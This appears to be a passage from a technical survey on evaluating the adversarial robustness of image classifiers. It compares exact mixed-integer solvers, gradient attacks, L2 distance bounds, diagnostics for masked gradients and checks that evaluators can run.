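An exact solver finds the nearer pocket by checking both states of the ReLU. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size 1 with the unit off and 0.6 with it on, so the solver returns 0.6.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Once every variable has a value, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without checking them individually. For L2, the objective is a sum of squared changes, which is quadratic, so the method needs a solver for mixed-integer quadratic problems.

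*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every instance of this problem in polynomial time, though particular networks can be much easier.

In practice, the difficulty depends mainly on how many units can change state within the permitted perturbations. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that an average of only 121 could do so for L∞ perturbations up to 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, their solver ran out of time on just 0.31 per cent of the images at an L∞ limit of 8/255, but that network had been trained for provable robustness. Croce and Hein say this approach requires a prohibitive amount of computation for large, normally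 trained networks.

Faster verifiers give a lower bound on the minimum distance instead of finding it exactly. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound for L∞ was less than half the exact minimum distance. A wide gap between an attack's result and a lower bound may therefore come from a loose bound, a weak attack or both.

### Attacks against exact distances

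*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with an exact solver on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, using L∞ and L1 distances but not L2. The tests targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, and the solver searched for closer examples until it had found the minimum distance to within 0.001.

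For L∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained version. In both groups its distances were on average 11.6 per cent shorter than the attack's. For L1 on the adversarially trained network, it finished 64 cases, and its distances were on average 6.3 per cent shorter. These averages leave out the cases the solver couldn't finish, where the gap might be different.

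Some errors are also much larger than the averages. Carlini and colleagues found many cases where the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's result. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the two-pocket network. The attack found that example when it started with a small step towards it, but random initial steps made little difference.

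Exact distances also show whether a defence moves the boundary or only makes attacks fail. In the 35 L∞ cases that the solver finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, but it reduced the distance in seven of them.

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on four MNIST networks of the same design, again only for L∞. Each network was trained for the perturbation size in its row. The last column excludes images that the network misclassified without perturbation.

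| L∞ limit | Error without attack (%) | Error under PGD (%) | Exact error (%) | Vulnerable images that PGD missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43 |

PGD was most likely to miss an error when the image's minimum distance was close to the limit. This is also a concern for minimum-norm attacks, because they have to find errors in a ball barely large enough to contain one. A line search around PGD has the same difficulty in its last attempts.

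Using several attacks reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and kept the best result for each image. On average, these distances were 2.04 to 4.65 per cent above the exact values. They were also almost perfectly correlated with the exact values, with an average R² above 0.99, so the attacks were reliable for comparing images even where they overestimated the distance. The same check is not possible on a large ImageNet network because the exact values are unknown.

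### An L2 bound near the boundary

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a guarantee for L2 that doesn't need an exact solver. Their method follows the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the original image and finds the first point where this straight line crosses the boundary. If that point is at distance t, the true minimum d satisfies

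t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t.

The upper bound always holds when pixel limits are ignored. The lower bound holds only for images close enough to the boundary, and ρ can be any value between √2 and 2. Brau and colleagues recommend ρ = 1.461, which puts the true minimum at at least 68 per cent of t.

How close the image must be depends on how sharply the margin curves. For ρ = 1.461, the guarantee covers distances up to at least

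0.135 × (smallest gradient norm near the boundary) ÷ (largest second derivative there).

On the curved boundary from earlier sections, with margin 1 − a − ab, the line reaches the boundary at t = 1. The true minimum is 0.818, which is above the lower bound t/ρ = 0.684. In the two-pocket network t is also 1, but the true minimum is 0.6, and the lower bound fails because the ReLU changes the slope abruptly, which breaks the smoothness assumption. Smoothing the corner slightly would restore the assumption, but the large second derivative there would shrink the region where the bound is guaranteed.

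In a real network, nobody knows the smallest gradient or the largest second derivative over a whole region. Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the size of the region from experiments on four classifiers, using a penalty attack as the reference for the true distance. That attack can itself miss the closest adversarial example, so although the theorem is proven, the estimated size of the region is only as reliable as the attack.

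### Flat, saturated and masked gradients

A wrong pocket is at least a real error. When the gradient is close to zero or nearly random, an attack may find no error at all, or only one much farther away. Each family of attacks reacts differently:

- In a penalty attack, a tiny gradient gives the misclassification term almost no influence, so the norm term keeps the perturbation near zero. ALMA and PDGD raise the weight until the perturbation grows, but the weight may then be far too high outside the flat region.
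- DDN, FMN and APGD can cope with a small gradient because they rescale it, but if it is mostly rounding error, they take full-length steps in random directions.
- DeepFool and FAB divide the margin by the gradient norm. With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 0.001, the estimated distance is 1,000, although no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart.
- Brendel–Bethge avoids a flat region around the original image but still needs useful gradients along the boundary.

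If the gradient is exactly zero at the starting point, none of these methods has a direction to follow.

Some defences cause these problems, by design or by accident. Saturated probabilities can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, as in defensive distillation. JPEG compression rounds values, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random changes to the image produce a different gradient on every pass. Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated, because adversarial examples still exist but following the gradient no longer finds them.

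### Diagnosing a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned these problems into six automatic tests. The tests raise a warning if:

1. The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it.
2. The loss changes by an average of 10 per cent or more at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001.
3. The final image is correctly classified, although the attack found an error earlier in the run.
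4. The best loss is still improving by at least 1 per cent of its total range over the last ten steps.
5. The perturbation fools a substitute model but not the real one.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

The experiments applied the tests to seven defences, using 100 images per model. Other researchers had already shown most of these defences to be weaker than claimed. Because the perturbation budget was fixed, the experiments measure changes in accuracy, not in minimum L2 distance.

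| Defence | Main problem | Main correction | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradient vanishes | use logits | 95 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All activation | noisy gradient | average over 2,000 noisy copies | 67 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | noisy gradient | average over noisy copies | 32 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | only 10 steps | 100 steps | 48 | 0 |
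| Detector of adversarial images | small, unscaled gradient | scale the gradient, 100 steps | 77 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | attack on a substitute model | approximate the missing gradient | 74 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | trapped in the "reject" class | change the loss, more steps | 75 | 3 |

For JPEG compression, the correction applies the real compression in the forward pass but replaces it with the identity function in the backward pass. This gives the attack a usable gradient direction while still testing each candidate image on the real model.

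A strong attack with default settings didn't always avoid these failures. On the distilled model, accuracy under APGD was 99 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and zero with the DLR loss. On the detector, it was 3 per cent with cross-entropy and 68 per cent with DLR. Using either loss alone would have made one of these defences look strong.

The sixth test also raised warnings on six published robust models that had seemed sound. On the Carmon CIFAR-10 model, for example, APGD without a size limit failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six models' robustness figures are unreliable. The warning proves that the attack can get stuck, but not that a better attack would lower accuracy much at the tested size. Pintor and colleagues also stress that an attack that passes every test may still miss errors.

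### Solvers that test before they stop

Most attacks stop when they reach their step limit, whether or not they have converged. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. PyGRANSO stops when the solution is, to within a set tolerance, both feasible (it satisfies the constraints) and stationary (no small permitted change would improve the objective, to a first approximation).

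PWCF solves the fixed-budget problem. It caps the margin loss just beyond the boundary, because otherwise the solver keeps increasing the loss instead of keeping the perturbation within its limit. It can also combine many constraints into a single function that is zero only if all of them hold. The table shows accuracy under L2 attack for two adversarially trained models, using the better of two losses for each method.

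| Data set and L2 limit | APGD (%) | PWCF (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet-100, 4.7 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 40.9 |

The two methods are about equally strong, but they don't fool exactly the same images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, combining them lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Some of that drop may come from combining two losses rather than from the second solver.

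In a timing example from Liang and colleagues, only the version with combined constraints finished one CIFAR-10 case within the 600-second limit. The example uses L∞, so it is weak evidence about running time in L2.

PyGRANSO could also minimise the norm directly, which Liang and colleagues left for later work. Its stopping tests would then show whether a run had converged, but not whether it had found the nearest pocket. In the two-pocket network, a = 1 and a = −0.6 are both feasible and stationary, so a run could stop at either. In the fixed-budget problem, even the original image is feasible and stationary if the loss is flat around it. A solver's report of convergence is therefore useful only alongside a check that the attack succeeded.

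### What an evaluator can check

Checks on an attack cannot prove that its upper bound is the true minimum, but several that need little computation catch the failures above. The easiest is to measure the success rate with no limit on the perturbation size. If the rate is below 100 per cent, as it was for FMN on the provable MNIST defence, the median distance is not yet trustworthy.

The evaluator can double the number of passes on a sample of images. If the distances keep falling, the attack needs a longer run. A longer run may help only the hardest images, so individual distances are worth checking as well as the median. If the distances stop falling, the attack has converged, but possibly to a local minimum farther from the image than the true minimum.

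Restarting the attack, especially from varied starting points, tests whether it has stopped at a local minimum. Starting from random noise may lead every run to the same one, so some runs should start from real images of other classes. Targeting the highest-scoring wrong classes adds further variety.

Finally, the evaluator should run an attack from a different family. After DDN or FMN, Brendel–Bethge is a good choice because it approaches the boundary from the misclassified side. If the gradients are suspect, the second attack should not use them. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified. It needs only the predicted label. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that it may take hundreds of thousands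 of updates, so it is practical only for a small sample of images. If it finds smaller perturbations than the gradient attacks on that sample, the gradients are probably misleading and the other distances need to be measured again.
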